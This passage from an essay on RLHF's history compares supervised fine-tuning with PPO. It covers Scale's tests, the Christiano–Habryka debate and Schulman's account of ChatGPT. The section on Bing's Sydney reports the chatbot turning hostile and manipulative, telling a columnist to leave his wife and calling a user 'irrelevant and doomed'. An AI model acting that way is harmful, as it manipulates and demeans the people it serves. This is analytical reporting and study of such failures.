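Scale had both models classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about equal to the older one's accuracy with examples. When Scale asked the models to explain their classifications, its workers preferred the newer model's explanation about 75% of the time in a sample of 100, even though the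 older model had an example to follow. The newer model could also write a rhyming poem, which the older one mostly couldn't.

But its summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer. When asked for one sentence, it averaged 42 words, against 23 for the older model, and never used fewer than 32. Scale thought the extra text was usually helpful. Given the Reflection team's trouble with length, some of the improvement may have come from labelers who like long answers.

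PPO seems to have helped most when the user gave a bare instruction, which is how most people talk to a chatbot. Developers who already had a good prompt with examples gained little or lost a bit. One person who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year said that the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and that the improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear. Christiano said roughly the same. Comparing the two later models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may also have had better data.

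### What separated ChatGPT from GPT-3

Christiano and Habryka argued about this in early 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT came out. Christiano had written that RLHF wasn't very important commercially yet. Habryka was confused that anyone could think so, and said RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Christiano gave different reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was easy for anyone to use, and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary people as an assistant, whereas the API was for developers. People also hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT surprised them and went viral. He expected any large differences in ability to come mostly from improvements unrelated to RLHF. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "via supervised learning on good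 dialogs".

Habryka thought writing good enough dialogues would have been much harder. He thought the whole reason to work on RLHF was its flexibility, since a developer can use it to train a model toward almost anything people can judge. He particularly doubted that written examples could stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that OpenAI probably wrote supervised data for ChatGPT anyway, as it had for InstructGPT, and that written examples give finer control over what a model does than comparisons do. He thought imitation just works somewhat worse. He blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on their far weaker underlying models.

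Habryka is wrong that RLHF was the only real difference. John Schulman told Patel that OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022 and was quite good at language and code. Schulman also thinks the chat format helped. Earlier instruction-following models had to complete a text in a helpful way, which he calls a poorly defined task that confused both the model and the labelers. People already had an intuitive idea of what a helpful robot should be like, so they could judge a chat more easily, and the model's personality became more coherent.

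Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold to the public. Schulman said you could have got decently close with GPT-3.5, but not by training once on answers written by people. He explained that people may write excellent answers that the model isn't capable of producing, so it can't learn to match them perfectly. He would have wanted several rounds in which people edit the model's outputs and the model trains on the edited versions, a process he described as looking "a bit more like RL". He thought this would have come pretty close, but called it non-trivial.

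Schulman is probably the best witness on this question, since he led the project and, having spent his career on reinforcement learning, has no reason to play it down. His answer mostly supports Christiano, with the important qualification that the supervised dialogues would have needed repeated human correction. He also said that putting a chat interface on text-davinci-003 would have come decently close to ChatGPT. The model was good at poetry but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limits. It had RLHF, so these shortcomings must have had some other cause, such as its data.

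Schulman recalled that Google's LaMDA, which had no reinforcement learning, was really good at chat, but that the examples in its paper looked like entertainment, with the model pretending to be some character. He contrasted this with a chatbot that could help him rewrite his code. So a supervised chatbot could hold a good conversation by early 2022, and part of what LaMDA lacked was a decision about its purpose.

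Some users did notice a jump. One of Christiano's readers had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive. The same reader tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was much better at conversation. But only ChatGPT was trained for conversation, so PPO may not explain the difference.

### Sydney

Later that February, Habryka thought he had better evidence. Microsoft had added a chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, to its search engine, Bing, and it became strange and hostile in long conversations. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the next best technology after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable".

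His view of the training came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, in a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Gwern guessed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had quickly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. He thought Microsoft had had only about two and a half months to respond to ChatGPT's success, and that no engineer with that deadline would choose reinforcement learning, which is hard to get working, over fine-tuning, which is easy. He also doubted that OpenAI would have shared its feedback data. Sydney repeated itself, as models without RLHF often do, and got stranger the longer a conversation went on. Models trained by imitation have this weakness because, once a conversation moves away from their examples, each odd reply makes the next one more likely to be odd.

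Microsoft later confirmed one part of this, that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had told Microsoft not to rush the model into Bing without training it further. Gwern took this as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. But "further training" could mean several things, and a later account by the journalist Charles Duhigg, who had sources at Microsoft, explicitly says that RLHF took place. Gwern suspects that those sources mixed up the order of events. He may be right, but it is still not known how Microsoft trained Sydney.

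It is also unclear when Sydney began to misbehave. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year, mostly India and Indonesia, with no complaints of this kind. Yet Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum from November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in which a user in India said Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that the exchange was real. Microsoft said it had tested the feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and Parakhin said the first version ran on one of Microsoft's own models. If the post is genuine, Sydney was already behaving badly before the rush that followed ChatGPT.

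Even if Gwern is right about the training, Sydney is a poor test of supervised learning. Another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did, though neither had gone through PPO, so Microsoft had probably just done a bad job. Sydney could also read search results, so once the press had written about its outbursts, asking about Sydney could fill its prompt with descriptions of them. GPT-4 may also have been harder to control. Schulman recalled that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions, which did use its reinforcement learning pipeline, gave some amazing answers and occasionally "pretty unhinged" ones.

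Habryka admitted that the quality of Sydney's data might be the problem, though he was skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's. "Unviable" was too strong a word, because Microsoft kept the chatbot running and shortened its conversations.

Gwern argued more persuasively that a test like Scale's misses part of the gap. It measures how well a model does on ordinary tasks, but companies that release a chatbot to the public also care how it behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Two models could do almost equally well on Yelp reviews and still differ greatly in how they handle such people. He and Habryka both thought ChatGPT had held up much better against them than Sydney had. PPO's training on bad answers would be expected to help in this situation, where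 a large company also has the most to lose.

### Billions of dollars and weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable. He thought Habryka was crediting each event with so much influence that the effects would add up to far more than the total.

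Habryka and Christiano were thinking of different totals. Habryka was counting $200 to 500 billion a year, including the AI spending of companies like Google and Microsoft. He assumed that this total could vary by about half from year to year and that about half of the variation, or $50 to 125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that. Christiano was happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5% on this broad definition. Another reader thought the total was inflated, because $50 billion a year from each of four big companies would pay for about 55,000 people at each. This reader guessed about $50 billion for all four together, which would make ChatGPT's $10 billion a much bigger share.

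They then estimated how much the money would speed up AI development. Christiano estimated that very capable AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly toward building such AI than most AI spending does, and because he saw some chance that the race between companies would matter a great deal. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing a report that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

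These estimates are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of them. If RLHF was responsible for half, Habryka's range becomes 4 to 8 weeks. On Christiano's view, a supervised ChatGPT would have had almost the same effect, so RLHF's share of his 1 to 4 weeks is close to nothing. He also thought that people would soon have discovered how good language models were anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He separately guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 saved a few days, based on an estimate that it sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

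These numbers are all rough, as both men said. They mostly disagree about how much one product can change the course of an industry. Christiano said that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to think events are more contingent.

### What a small or large gap would imply

If supervised training worked nearly as well as RLHF, the safety researchers had a lot of influence over OpenAI's choice of method, but the choice made little difference to the product. If it worked much worse, the choice mattered a great deal, but any company selling a chatbot would have had a strong reason to adopt RLHF, so the researchers mainly affected when it was adopted.

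Christiano's low estimate of RLHF's commercial value therefore weakens his claim that others would have replaced him. Habryka's estimate that RLHF was worth billions weakens his own case, because the more it was worth, the harder it is to believe that companies would have kept ignoring it for long.

The gap between supervised training and RLHF probably depended on the product. Supervised training seems to have been enough for developers using the API. RLHF seems to have helped more with a public chatbot, which has to answer bare instructions from people who don't know how to write prompts, some of whom will try hard to make it say something awful. So an OpenAI without RLHF specialists could have released a decent supervised chatbot, and would have felt pressure to improve on it only after embarrassing screenshots appeared.

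It might not have turned to RLHF even then. Its engineers would have seen that another round of human corrections made the chatbot better, as Schulman described, and could have kept adding rounds. Meta's engineers had InstructGPT's recipe when they gave up their own preference for written examples. Without that recipe, this team could have spent a long time on FeedME, getting a slightly better model each time, before anyone suggested training a reward model.
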